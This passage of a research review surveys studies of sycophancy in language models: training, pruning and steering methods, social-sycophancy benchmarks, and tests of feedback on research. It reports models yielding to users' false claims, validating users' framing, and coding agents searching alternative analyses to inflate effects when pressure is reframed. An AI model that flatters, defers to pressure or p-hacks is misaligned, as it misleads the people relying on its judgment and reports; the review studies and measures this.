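Across the 16 combinations of four models and four datasets, pressure training lowered yielding in 12, but at least one updating rate fell in nine of those. Joint training improved all three rates in nine of the 16. Plain supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses gave similar results. Pressure data lowered yielding in 13 combinations, with some loss of updating in nine of those, and joint data improved all three rates in nine of the 16.

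### A model that got worse

Qwen3 8B rarely yielded before training. DPO on the pressure pairs raised its yielding rate on all four datasets, by 4.5 to 17.4 points, and joint training raised it on three. Ma and colleagues call Qwen the hardest case because it performed so well before training. Its strong start can't fully explain the increases, though, because supervised fine-tuning on the same joint data improved all three of its rates on three datasets.

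One possible explanation lies in the training pairs, which seem to come from questions on which the models had already kept a correct answer under pressure, with few or no examples of the failure that training should correct. Llama 3.1 had 336 pressure pairs and Qwen had 1,006, and for every model the number of pairs is within three of the number of calibration questions on which it had kept a correct answer under pressure. DPO can widen the gap between the preferred and rejected responses while making both less likely, which could do more harm than good for a model that already gives the preferred response nearly every time. Nobody has tested this explanation, but a developer can avoid the problem by including questions on which the model gave way.

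Another weakness of the joint data is that the first answer is always right in the pressure pairs and always wrong in the evidence pairs. A model can therefore fit both sets by keeping its answer after an opinion and changing it after a note, without judging the content of either. Ma and colleagues' test has the same structure, so a model using this shortcut would also score well on it.

### Shared components

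Ma and colleagues also looked for the cause of the trade-off inside the models. They scored each MLP neuron and attention head by how much its response to the second message shifted the balance between the right answer and a wrong one. On TruthfulQA, the 50 neurons that mattered most for yielding to pressure and the 50 that mattered most for updating on evidence shared 32 to 45 neurons, depending on the model. Random selections of neurons would hardly overlap. For attention heads, the overlap was 26 to 35 out of 50. The average activation changes from pressure and evidence also pointed in similar directions, with cosines between 0.40 and 0.84 across models and datasets.

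Some of this similarity may come from the baseline. Both changes are measured from the question alone, so both include the effect of receiving any second message. Suppose any second message moves the activations by $s$, pressure adds $p$ and evidence adds $e$, where the three vectors are perpendicular and equally long. The cosine between $s+p$ and $s+e$ is then 0.5, even though the cosine between $p$ and $e$ is 0. The overlapping neurons could also include some that only help output the chosen answer. A second message containing neither pressure nor evidence, such as a request to repeat the answer, would be a better baseline.

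If the two directions do overlap, one remedy is to remove the shared part before steering. Ma and colleagues subtracted from the yielding direction $v_y$ its projection on the updating direction $v_u$, and did the same in reverse:

$$v_y^{\perp} = v_y - \frac{v_y \cdot v_u}{\lVert v_u\rVert^2}\,v_u, \qquad v_u^{\perp} = v_u - \frac{v_u \cdot v_y}{\lVert v_y\rVert^2}\,v_y$$

They counted a setting as selective if yielding didn't rise and both updating rates improved. Orthogonalising the directions raised the number of selective settings from five to ten out of 36. But the test used only 120 TruthfulQA questions, and the gains are small. Llama 3.1's best setting reduced yielding by 9.4 points (five answers) and added three corrections with a neutral note and one with the user's version. Qwen's only selective setting left yielding unchanged and added one correction of each kind. Gemma's best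 result came without orthogonalisation.

### Following sources other than the user

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) proposes a more general reason for the trade-off. It suggests that a model follows a user's false claim much as it follows a textbook or a search result, because it treats statements in its prompt as information and gives the user's too much weight.

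In one study, four commercial models received multiple-choice questions that they could answer correctly, with one added sentence in favour of a wrong option. The models followed the false claim most often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a lookup tool, less often when it came from the user, and less often still when it came from an unnamed acquaintance. They also followed it more often when the source's stated accuracy was higher. When the user and a professor backed different wrong options, a model that changed its answer usually chose the professor's option.

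Another experiment tested whether the models were trying to please the user. Half of the prompts said that the user would see the answer, and half said that only a private grader would. This made little difference to how often the models followed the user's false claim. Models that ignored these instructions would produce the same result, so Shapira and her co-authors included a separate choice that earned more points only if the user would see the response. The experiment is evidence against the models deliberately seeking the user's approval, but they could still have learned to agree in training because it won approval, and kept the habit when no user was watching.

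Shapira, Cheng and Orgad then compared how often each model adopted a claim when it came from the user and when it came from a credible source. In half of the questions, the model had first answered correctly and the claim was false, and in the other half, the model had answered incorrectly and the claim was true.

| Model | Adopts the user's position | Adopts a credible source's position |
|---|---|---|
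| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus looks much less sycophantic, but it is also much less willing to accept a credible correction. A model that accepted every true claim and no false ones would score 50%. Opus scored 27%, so it accepted at most 54% of the credible source's corrections. Sonnet scored 98%, so it accepted at least 96% of the same source's false claims.

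It can be reasonable for a model to accept a false claim from a reliable source. Suppose a model choosing among ten options gives A a probability of 95% and B a probability of 2%. A source then names B. The source is right 90% of the time, and its errors are spread evenly over the other options. By Bayes' rule, B is now about 1.7 times as likely as A, so the model should switch. Whether Sonnet accepted claims too readily or Opus rejected them too readily depends on how confident each was to begin with, which the adoption rates don't measure.

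Instructions against sycophancy, and steering in two open models, lowered adoption of both the user's and the source's positions. The two reductions were closely correlated (0.87 for the commercial models and 0.90 for the open ones), but they may still have differed in size. An intervention that always blocked one correction for every ten false claims would produce a correlation of 1 and could be well worth using.

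### Removing 1,000 weights

To test for a shared mechanism, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad set 1,000 weights to zero in Llama 3.1 8B and in Qwen2.5 7B. They chose the weights from 512 examples per model in which it gave in to a user. If $\ell$ is the loss on the sycophantic response, removing a weight $w$ changes it by approximately

$$-w\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}$$

A large positive score means that removing the weight should make the response less likely. They kept the weights that mattered most for neutral questions and general instructions, and removed the highest-scoring of the rest, about one weight in ten million.

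Removing the chosen weights reduced the share of held-out questions on which the user changed the model's answer. With the wording used to choose the weights, that share fell from 57.4% to 37.5% in Llama and from 51.3% to 29.4% in Qwen. It also fell with new wordings and on a new dataset. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size from the same matrices had almost no effect. The models mostly kept their general abilities. Llama's MMLU score rose from 57.0% to 57.7%, though Qwen's fell from 67.9% to 64.3%. Both models could still learn arbitrary labels from examples in the prompt.

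The drawback of pruning appeared when a reliable source offered a correction. The table shows how far a statement moved the model's log-odds in the direction the statement encouraged, before and after pruning.

| Statement | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| User asserts a wrong answer | 5.59 → 3.63 | 16.37 → 9.42 |
| Reliable source asserts the right answer | 6.14 → 2.86 | 24.86 → 18.72 |
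| User doubts a right answer | 3.33 → 2.97 | 14.05 → 8.53 |
| Reliable source doubts a wrong answer | 1.84 → 1.57 | 17.20 → 11.29 |

In Llama, pruning reduced the influence of the source's correct assertions by 53% and that of the user's wrong ones by only 35%, so it harmed good corrections more than it reduced sycophancy. In Qwen, the reductions were 25% and 42%, a somewhat better trade-off. None of the examples used to choose the weights involved a reliable source, so the reduced influence of correct assertions is good evidence that sycophancy and accepting good corrections share some mechanisms.

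Selecting weights with reliable-source examples instead, with no user opinion in the prompt, recovered 38.8% of the original sycophancy set in Llama and 30.2% in Qwen. Weights selected for plain factual recall overlapped with that set by 1% or less. Repeating the sycophancy selection with different examples recovered 84.7% of the set in Llama and 69.9% in Qwen, so fewer than half of the weights it reliably finds are also selected by the reliable-source examples. Pruning only the sycophancy weights that the reliable-source examples don't select would show whether an intervention can keep the model willing to accept good corrections.

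### Is sycophancy just ordinary updating?

These results support a weaker claim than the paper's title question suggests. Every source in the pruning experiment only asserts an answer or doubts one. The prompt may describe the source as reliable, but it contains no fact or argument that the model could check. The experiments link deference to users with deference to experts, but using a passage of evidence may be a different skill. The pruned models kept their scores on a reading-comprehension test, but that test seldom requires a model to abandon an answer it has already given, so it doesn't settle whether the two skills are separate.

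All the main tests were also multiple-choice, so any influence had to move the model from one listed option to another. Copying an option named in the prompt could explain part of the overlap. The mitigations that Shapira, Cheng and Orgad compared across models were prompts and steering, which change how a model responds without teaching it to tell evidence from pressure. However, joint training in Ma and colleagues' study often improved both behaviours, and SMART kept models receptive to correct suggestions while making them more accurate under pressure.

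There is further evidence in He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*. Their method, SPAE, first asks the model to quote any user pressure and any relevant information in the prompt. While the model answers, SPAE reduces its attention to the pressure and increases its attention to the information. If the pressure tokens receive a share $s$ of the attention, multiplying their weight by $\alpha$ changes the share to

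$$s' = \frac{\alpha s}{1-(1-\alpha)s}$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$, the value used for Qwen3.5 9B, a share of 20% falls to 7%. With SPAE, that model followed the user's wrong claim 6.0% of the time, down from 24.5%, and followed the supplied information 60.2% of the time, up from 50.5%. Accuracy when the user was right hardly changed, but it fell from 97.3% to 92.9% when $\alpha$ was 0.1 or less, so nearly erasing the user's opinion causes overcorrection.

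He and colleagues also compared methods in two-turn conversations. The scores below are the rate of following the information minus the rate of following the user's wrong claim, in percentage points.

| Method | Qwen3.5 4B | Qwen3.5 9B | Qwen2.5 14B | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 9.0 | 5.4 | 37.2 | 37.4 |
| Orthogonalised steering | 29.5 | 13.3 | 6.7 | 37.2 | 41.1 |
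| Instruction | 38.4 | 39.0 | 21.1 | 56.5 | 69.1 |
| SPAE | 49.6 | 56.6 | 26.8 | 60.4 | 74.5 |

The instruction, which explains the difference between information and unsupported claims, beat Ma and colleagues' steering method on every model and needs no access to activations. Covering both probably matters, since Bhalla and Gligorić found that a plain instruction against sycophancy made Llama agree more and made Claude Haiku and Claude Opus more likely to disagree with the user.

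In He and colleagues' benchmark, the information that conflicts with the model's answer is deliberately false, and the model scores a point for following it. The benchmark also leaves out questions that the model initially gets wrong. The results therefore show that developers can control the influence of users and documents separately, but not that SPAE helps a model correct its mistakes. Greater attention to supplied text could even be harmful if the text is unreliable.

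### Training data and a release test

Training data has to vary pressure and evidence independently to teach a model the difference between them. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) pairs each question with two contexts that support opposite positions, while the user presses for the same position in both. The reward compares each response with the model's own response to the same context without pressure. The model scores well only if it ignores the user's pressure and still changes its position when the context changes.

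When the reward had separate terms for resisting pressure and following the context, removing a term mainly weakened the behaviour it was meant to protect. Removing the pressure term raised Llama 3.1's drift under pressure from 0.03 to 0.15 but left its sensitivity to context at about 0.4. Removing the term for adopting the position the opposing context supports lowered sensitivity to 0.24 and left drift near 0.04.

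The method's design is more convincing than its measured gains. On factual questions, Llama drifted no less with the full method than it did untrained. On opinion questions, drift fell from 0.07 to 0.03, but the paper prints the same four scores for the trained model on both kinds of question, so one set may be a copying error. The classifier that supplied the rewards also produced most of the test scores. Mohsin and colleagues report that supervised fine-tuning alone sharply reduced sensitivity to context, but their figure for Llama is −0.78, and the measure can't be negative because it averages probabilities.

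A developer can borrow the crossed design for ordinary fine-tuning or DPO. The following cases would stop the type of message from giving away the answer:

| Model's first answer | Next message | Target response |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Unsupported wrong opinion | Keep the answer |
| Right | Evidence that supports the answer, or an irrelevant note | Keep the answer |
| Wrong | Evidence for the right answer | Correct the answer |
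| Wrong | Unsupported opinion for another wrong answer | Reconsider without adopting the suggestion |

Both evidence and unsupported claims should appear sometimes in the user's own words and sometimes in a document. Otherwise the model may learn to trust documents and distrust people. In some examples, the user should correctly disagree without giving evidence, and the target response should recheck the answer instead of automatically defending it.

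Before release, the developer should compare the trained model's yielding and updating rates with those of the original model, using both framings of the evidence, and decide in advance how large a drop in the updating rate is acceptable. Suppose the limit is five percentage points, and training changes the outcome on 16% of the initially wrong questions, half in each direction, so the measured change is zero. With 400 such questions, the margin of error is about 3.9 points, so a drop of more than five points is unlikely. With 100 questions, the margin is about 7.8 points, so the test can't rule out a drop above the limit.

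## Transfer from factual questions to open-ended feedback and advice

Most of the methods so far train, edit or steer a model with questions that have a correct answer, partly because the results are easy to score. But people also ask models for feedback on their writing or advice about a quarrel, where there may be no correct answer. Earlier results on transfer are mixed. Wei and colleagues' true/false training slightly reduced agreement with opinions, whereas the ordinary training that Yang and colleagues tracked made models better at keeping correct answers but worse on social sycophancy. Few studies have changed a model using factual questions and then tested it on open-ended feedback and advice, so much of the evidence comes from one experiment and the two tests it used.

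### The feedback task

Sharma and colleagues' feedback task uses mathematical solutions, 300 arguments and 400 poems. The assistant comments on each text twice, once with a remark about whether the user likes it or wrote it and once without. GPT-4 picks the more positive of the two comments. *Feedback positivity* is the share of texts for which it picks the comment written with the user's remark. Since GPT-4 has to choose one, a remark with no effect should give a score of about 50%. The order of the comments can also affect the choice, so *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) judges each pair twice, once in each order.

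A single positivity score doesn't show whether a model is following the user's opinion. For example, a model that scores 70% both when the user likes a text and when the user dislikes it tends to be kinder when the user adds a remark, regardless of the opinion expressed. Sharma and colleagues therefore subtract the score for disliked texts from the score for liked texts. This difference, called feedback sycophancy, is zero for the model above and 65 points for a model with scores of 85% and 20%.

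A reader can sometimes tell which comment was fairer, though the difference itself doesn't show this. One of the arguments included the premise that the sun looks white from space because sunlight contains all the visible colours. Claude 2 called this premise accurate when the user liked the argument and flawed when the user disliked it. Feedback sycophancy can therefore include false statements about checkable facts, as well as unearned praise.

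### What an ELEPHANT score means

ELEPHANT uses a judge model to mark whether each reply shows validation, indirectness (avoiding direct guidance) or acceptance of the user's framing, without a neutral version of the request for comparison. For example, one user who had nearly been hit by a car while longboarding asked how to become more fearless. GPT-4o accepted the framing and offered strategies for becoming fearless, while a human adviser replied that the fear was normal and useful.

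A score is the share of replies that show the behaviour, and the target isn't zero. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, the first version of the ELEPHANT paper, compared eight models with people who had answered the same questions:

| Behaviour | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | 76% | 22% |
| Indirect language | 87% | 20% |
| Accepting the framing | 90% | 60% |

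People accepted the framing in most cases, presumably often because nothing was wrong with it. The scores also partly reflect how a model generally writes. GPT-4o used "might help" in 37% of its replies, and a model that hedges like this with everyone will score high on indirectness even if the user's views don't influence it.

The judge is reasonably reliable, matching the majority of three human annotators on more than 83% of examples for every behaviour. However, a lower score doesn't necessarily mean better advice. When Cheng and colleagues told GPT-4o to avoid each behaviour, all the scores fell, but the model often challenged the user's framing only superficially.

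Reddit posts also served as a test for overcorrection, because readers there vote on whether the writer was at fault. Asking Llama 4 Scout for direct advice, even if critical, cut the share of at-fault writers it excused from 34% to 8%. But it also raised the share of blameless writers it blamed from 38% to 77%, and overall accuracy fell.

The published version, *ELEPHANT*, adds a test that gives the model the same conflict from each side's perspective. On average, the 11 models tested gave both parties a "not in the wrong" verdict in 48% of cases. This test comes closest to the yielding rate because it measures whether the verdict changes with the person asking.

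### A direct test of transfer

After removing 1,000 weights to reduce factual sycophancy, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad ran both kinds of test on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They compared this pruning with random pruning, steering and two instructions. The "reflective" instruction tells the model to consider whether a claim is correct before agreeing, and the "assertive" one tells it to put truth before approval and point out flawed assumptions. Each cell gives the Llama score and then the Qwen score, in per cent.

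| Measure | Original | Pruned | Random pruning | Reflective | Assertive | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers changed by the user | 57.4 / 51.3 | 37.5 / 29.4 | 57.4 / 50.8 | 21.8 / 48.3 | 43.2 / 43.6 | 55.0 / 50.3 |
| Feedback positivity | 49.4 / 42.2 | 49.9 / 47.9 | 54.5 / 45.9 | 25.3 / 29.1 | 34.9 / 21.4 | 45.7 / 49.8 |
| Validation | 88 / 91 | 83 / 87 | 91 / 89 | 92 / 91 | 88 / 86 | 81 / 92 |
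| Indirectness | 96 / 100 | 99 / 98 | 96 / 100 | 99 / 100 | 96 / 100 | 97 / 100 |
| Accepted framing, advice questions | 97 / 98 | 96 / 99 | 99 / 99 | 95 / 100 | 93 / 99 | 98 / 100 |
| Accepted framing, subjective statements | 91 / 95 | 91 / 98 | 92 / 95 | 69 / 95 | 50 / 82 | 91 / 97 |
| Moral judgments reversed | 33 / 54 | 28 / 52 | 34 / 53 | 18 / 48 | 14 / 61 | 66 / 62 |

Pruning did not make feedback less positive in either model, despite its effect on factual sycophancy. No intervention much changed the models' acceptance of the user's framing in advice questions. With subjective statements, the assertive instruction reduced this acceptance in both models, and the reflective instruction reduced it in Llama.

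The feedback scores are imprecise. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 74 solutions, 22 arguments and 28 poems, and the average gives each group equal weight. An average from a test this small has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Random pruning moved the average score by 5.1 points in Llama and 3.7 in Qwen. The pruning method's changes of 0.5 and 5.7 points are therefore well within the margin of error.

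There may also have been no feedback sycophancy to remove. If the scores compare comments on a text the user likes with neutral comments, as in the original task, a model unaffected by the user's opinion would score about 50%. Before any intervention, Llama scored 49.4% and Qwen 42.2%.

This also makes the low scores under the two instructions ambiguous. If the neutral comments came from the same instructed model, a score of 25.3% would mean that the model overcorrected, becoming harsher because the user liked the text. If they came from the original model, the instruction may have made all comments harsher. Comparing comments on texts the user likes and dislikes, under the same instruction, would settle this.

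The reflective instruction also cut Llama's MMLU accuracy from 57.0% to 35.9%, and both instructions roughly halved Qwen's accuracy on trivia questions. The instructions affected factual sycophancy and feedback differently. In Qwen, the reflective one lowered feedback positivity by 13 points but factual sycophancy by only 3.

The steering results provide little evidence about transfer because steering hardly reduced factual sycophancy. The researchers changed only the activation at the last token of the prompt. That may be enough to influence a one-letter answer, but the model writes a comment of several paragraphs without further steering.

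### Training on advice itself

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes training on open-ended conversations instead. Anthropic used an automated classifier to find about 38,000 conversations in which people asked its assistant, Claude, what to do in their own lives. The classifier judged whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. It found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when the user pushed back and 9% when the user didn't.

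Anthropic identified the ways users pushed back, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail, and used them to create synthetic relationship scenarios. For each scenario, the model in training wrote two responses, and another instance of Claude graded how well they followed Anthropic's published principles for Claude.

Anthropic tested the new models on real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Users had shared these conversations through the feedback button. Each new model received part of a conversation as if it had written the earlier replies, then continued it. This is demanding because models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance, and its rate was also lower across guidance as a whole. Mythos Preview, another new model,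 improved similarly.

Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 differ in far more than this training data, and Anthropic acknowledges that it can't say how much the data contributed. The right comparison would be with a copy of Opus 4.7 trained without the relationship scenarios. If some of the test conversations were chosen because Opus 4.6 failed in them, the test would also favour Opus 4.7. Suppose two models are each sycophantic in 20% of conversations, but in different ones. On a test made up of the older model's failures, the newer model would look much better without being any less sycophantic overall.

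The grading adds some further doubt. A Claude model graded both the training and test responses, though staff checked a small sample by hand. The classifier also counts keeping a position as a good sign, so it could reward a model for dismissing a user who has supplied important new context.

Even if the training caused the whole improvement, the result would show transfer from one kind of advice to another. That wouldn't conflict with the pruning results, which concern transfer from multiple-choice questions to advice.

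### Why factual improvements may not carry over

Transfer may be limited because different forms of sycophancy depend on separate mechanisms. Vennemeyer and colleagues could steer praise and agreement independently, and Sharma and colleagues found that optimising answers against Claude 2's reward model increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* gave one model four personas and found that a persona's tendency to abandon factual answers did not necessarily predict how kindly it judged the user's work. Ye and colleagues note that GPT-5, which OpenAI had changed to reduce sycophancy, still scores high on ELEPHANT, a benchmark of social sycophancy.

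The best evidence of weak transfer in the pruning experiment comes from moral judgments, which Qwen reversed 54% of the time before pruning, leaving plenty of room to improve. If pruning had reduced the log-odds of a reversal as much as it reduced the log-odds of giving in on facts, the reversal rate would have fallen to about 32%, but it fell only to 52%. The test appears to have had 100 items, so chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

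The same calculation shows that the framing test was too insensitive to detect transfer. With an equal reduction in log-odds, Llama would still have accepted the framing on about 93.5% of advice questions, down from 97%, and a 100-item test could easily miss that drop. The yes-or-no verdict also misses replies that still accept the framing but less eagerly. A finer scale would help, as would a check that the test can detect a known difference. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) includes such a check, and its ratings were consistently higher for models that the researchers had prompted to be highly sycophantic.

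A third possible explanation is that the training formats are too narrow. Choosing an answer letter under pressure gives a model no practice in criticising a poem or questioning the premise of a request. Even on factual questions, Zhang and colleagues' models learned to resist objections to their answers much better than they learned to resist wrong opinions stated in the question. Anthropic's results would fit this explanation, since the topics changed but the format didn't.

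*A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) shows that a small intervention, tuning selected neurons, made two Gemma 2 models less likely to prefer sycophantic responses to open-ended questions and to questions about politics, philosophy and language research. However, the open-ended test has only 53 questions, and it measures preferences between responses, so it doesn't show whether the models would write better feedback.

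For now, insensitive tests seem the best explanation for the unchanged framing scores on advice questions, while separate mechanisms probably account for some of the differences between praise and factual agreement. There is too little evidence to say how much the training format matters, but another of Sharma and colleagues' tests could help because it puts a factual error in an open-ended task. They wrote 300 prompts that attributed 15 famous poems to the wrong poets and asked for an analysis. They used only poems the assistant could otherwise attribute correctly, and counted how often it repeated the error without correcting it. If a model trained on multiple-choice questions corrects these attributions but still overpraises users' own poems, the training format is probably not the main obstacle. If it repeats the wrong names, the training hasn't carried over to factual errors in longer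 replies, and the developer should add such examples before concluding that praise needs a separate remedy.

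## Feedback on research hypotheses and analyses

Researchers usually ask for feedback on a hypothesis before anyone knows whether it is true. Without a known correct answer for the model to keep or abandon, nobody can calculate a yielding rate. The researcher may also know more about the subject than the model does, in which case some deference is reasonable. Atwell and colleagues allow for this by treating a user's view as possible evidence, and *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) measures how a model's conformity depends on its own uncertainty.

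Most proposals have several weaknesses, and a good reviewer picks out the one that could ruin the study rather than just agreeing or disagreeing. A model can be lenient without writing anything false, for example by dwelling on the sample size and mentioning a fatal confound (an outside factor that could explain the result) last. If the model leaves out the confound altogether, it may have failed to recognise it, or the researcher's hopes may have influenced the reply. Only the latter is sycophantic agreement. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) makes a similar distinction for data analysis.

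### Examples that fit the user's guess

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested how agreeable help affects a person trying to discover something. They showed 557 people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to work out the rule behind the sequence. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but the sequence also fits narrower rules, such as even numbers that increase by two. Participants stated a guess and their confidence in it, received a new sequence from GPT-5.1, and guessed again, making three guesses in all.

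When the new sequences came from a fixed list of random even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule. Only 5.9% did with GPT-5.1's default behaviour, and 8.4% when the model was instructed to pick sequences that fitted the participant's guess. Participants' confidence fell by 56.8 points out of 100 with random sequences, but rose by 5.4 with the default model and by 9.5 with the model instructed to fit their guess.

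True examples can mislead, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose the true rule is "any even numbers", and one in ten of the sequences it allows goes up in twos. After seeing 2, 4, 6, a person gives "up in twos" a probability of 70% and "any even numbers" 30%. The person guesses "up in twos", and the model offers 8, 10, 12. This sequence is ten times as likely under "up in twos" as under the true rule, so a person who takes it for a random example should now be 96% sure of the wrong rule. A random example would have ruled out that guess nine times out of ten.

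Batista and Griffiths prove a general result about this. Let $h$ be a hypothesis, $d_0$ the first evidence and $d_1$ an example that the model generates from whichever hypothesis the person states. If people state hypotheses as often as they believe them, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[p(h \mid d_0, d_1)\right] = p(h \mid d_0)$$

In the example, 70% of people state the narrow rule and become 96% sure of it. The other 30% state the broad rule and receive random even numbers, which go up in twos 10% of the time. The average belief in the narrow rule is 0.70 × 0.96 + 0.30 × 0.10 × 0.96, or about 70%, which is where it started. The group is no closer to the truth, even though most individuals have become more certain.

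Two of the other conditions are useful for designing interventions. When the model was prompted to be enthusiastic and validating, 11.8% of participants found the rule, no worse than with the default. The harm therefore seems to come more from the choice of examples than from praise, and a grader looking for flattery would miss it. When the model contradicted each guess, 14.1% found the rule, about half as many as with random sequences. A sequence such as 2, 8, 14 contradicts "up in twos" but still suggests equal steps. Training a model to disagree more could therefore miss much of the benefit of evidence chosen without regard to the person's guess.

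The fivefold comparison was exploratory, and a planned comparison between the default model and the contradicting one only just reached significance. More people also dropped out of the random group, where 16.1% gave no final confidence rating. But if a similar share gave no final guess and none of them would have found the rule, the group's discovery rate would still be about 25%. A number puzzle with two new examples is very different from a research programme. Batista and Griffiths also changed only the prompts of an existing model and did not test training or steering.

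### Pressure on the analysis

A model can favour a researcher's hypothesis by choosing an analysis that supports it. Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (p-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result). They gave two coding agents four published political science datasets with null or near-null results, and combined two framings of the research with four levels of pressure to find an effect. Neither agent had been trained or steered against sycophancy.

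According to the summary in *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026), the agents' estimates stayed stable under ordinary prompts, and they refused direct requests for significant results, treating such requests as scientific misconduct. However, when the prompt described searching for favourable analyses as a way of reporting uncertainty, both agents searched systematically through alternative specifications. The estimates grew more in studies whose designs left more analytical choices open.

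Models were similarly sensitive to wording in a broader test of research ethics. In *SciIntBench*, Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna (2026) asked 16 existing models for help with research misconduct. On average, the models refused 79.4% of the most overt requests and 28.3% of the most covert. They refused 71.6% of overt requests that a researcher presented as a practical shortcut, and 90.5% of those from a naive or misguided researcher. An evaluator who applies only blunt pressure, such as "make this significant", may therefore find little sycophancy to remove. *SciIntBench* also tests whether models refuse misconduct, which is a different skill from noticing an honest researcher's mistake.

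Balani and Panda ran their own experiment on how a model reports finished results. They wrote four statistical summaries and paired each with four prompts, all of which presented the study as the user's own. One prompt asked for a neutral description, and another asked for an honest assessment. A third told the model to search for anything that supported the findings, and the fourth for anything that undermined them. They collected 30 replies for each combination, 480 in total, from an existing model that they don't name. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of replies that a judge model marked as reaching a wrong conclusion, and the second is the percentage it marked for a change in tone.

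| Data | Neutral | Honest | Find support | Find fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0 / 0 | 0 / 10 | 3 / 47 | 97 / 100 |
| Apparent effect due to a confound | 0 / 7 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 13 | 0 / 83 |
| No effect, adequate sample | 0 / 0 | 0 / 7 | 0 / 90 | 7 / 100 |
| No clear effect, small sample | 3 / 3 | 13 / 7 | 100 / 97 | 70 / 100 |

Tone often changed when the conclusion did not. With the confounded data, for example, the fault-finding prompt made the language more negative or defensive in 83% of replies, although every reply reached the right conclusion. The judge was supposed to mark tone only when the conclusion was correct, but it gave both marks to nearly all the replies in the top right cell. The second number is therefore best read as a measure of any change in tone, whether or not the conclusion was correct.

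The wrong conclusions were seldom sycophantic. The judge found that only 5 of the 480 replies presented a result more favourably than the data allowed. With the small sample, the support-seeking prompt led the model to declare a credible null result, although the data couldn't distinguish a true null from an effect that the study had missed. The fault-finding prompt caused more errors. It led the model to cast unwarranted doubt on a real effect in 29 of 30 replies, and to draw 21 wrong conclusions about the small sample. Balani and Panda overlook those 21 when they attribute nearly all the errors to two other combinations of prompt and dataset, which account for 59 of the 88.

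These results are a reason for caution about trying to cure sycophancy by making a model harsher. But each row of the table uses a single summary, so 30 similar replies show only that the model treated that summary consistently. The last two prompts also asked for one-sided readings, so a model that supplies one is partly following instructions. Some of the model's objections to the real effect, such as the study's use of the same model as its judge, might be fair in a real review, but the judge knew that the effect was real and marked the resulting doubt as an error.

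A prompt can also make a model look more accurate by making it more lenient. *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (2026), a blog post about coding agents, reports a result from another study, SocSci-Repro-Bench. A prompt that favoured confirmation raised Codex's accuracy on reproducible tasks from 62.1% to 74.1%, but cut its detection of non-reproducible ones from 90% to 60%. In a test where 80% of the tasks were reproducible, overall accuracy would rise from 67.7% to 71.3%. If only half were reproducible, it would fall from about 76% to 67%.

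### Interventions remain untested on research feedback

No published study appears to have trained or steered a model against sycophancy and then measured its critiques of research plans, papers or hypotheses. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on school science questions, but those have settled answers. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) points out that even the evidence that agreeable models reinforce a user's premise comes from social settings. It does describe how the same loop could arise in research, when a model elaborates a tentative idea and the researcher's next prompt treats the elaboration as established. It is therefore unknown whether the effects of these methods transfer to research feedback.

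The trained models closest to this use are automated peer reviewers. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026), a survey, describes how developers fine-tune models on real reviews because prompted models tend to write overly positive and generic ones. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) compared GPT-5-mini's reviews of 1,441 conference papers with human reviews and found that the model inflated the ratings of weaker papers. But fine-tuning could reduce leniency toward every author without reducing feedback sycophancy, which is partiality to the model's own user.

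### A test with matched proposals

Several existing studies supply parts of an adequate test. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) inserts logical contradictions into conference papers, so that a review system has a definite error to find. *MMReview* (2025) rewrites the strengths in human reviews as weaknesses and vice versa, then asks models whether the altered judgments fit the paper. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), models rated 90 research proposals. Their ratings of identical text changed depending on whether it was labeled as the judging model's work or another model's, but actual authorship had no significant effect.

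Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, comes closest to the full design. She gave ChatGPT a verified set of organic chemistry results and five altered versions. It detected three of the five planted errors when asked neutrally, and the other two after being told that a teaching assistant had seen something wrong. In one of these two, it identified a mistake in the units but kept a conclusion that no longer followed, so a test should score detecting an error separately from correcting it. ChatGPT also raised speculative concerns about the verified results, a problem that a test with only flawed cases would miss. The pilot had only six conversations, and some of the altered versions changed more than one detail.

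To test an intervention, a developer could combine these ideas as follows:

1. Collect short proposals and analyses from several fields, and have specialists check that they contain no fatal flaw.
2. Make a second version of each with one planted error, such as a confound, an unsuitable control group or a conclusion that the data can't support. Keep the length and style the same, and use kinds of error that the intervention's training data did not contain.
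3. Present both versions as the user's work and, in separate conversations, as a stranger's. Add a version that names no author, because mentioning a stranger may itself invite criticism.
4. Ask for the most serious weaknesses in order of importance, using the same request each time.
5. Run everything on the original model and on the changed one.

Comparing feedback on the user's proposals with feedback on strangers' proposals shows whether authorship affects the feedback, but not whether the feedback is good. Suppose a model flags the flaw in 80% of strangers' flawed proposals and 50% of the user's, and after training it flags 45% of both. The 30-point gap has closed, but with 100 flawed proposals under each label, the model now finds 90 flaws instead of 130. Users also get worse feedback on their own work, where the model finds 45 flaws instead of 50.

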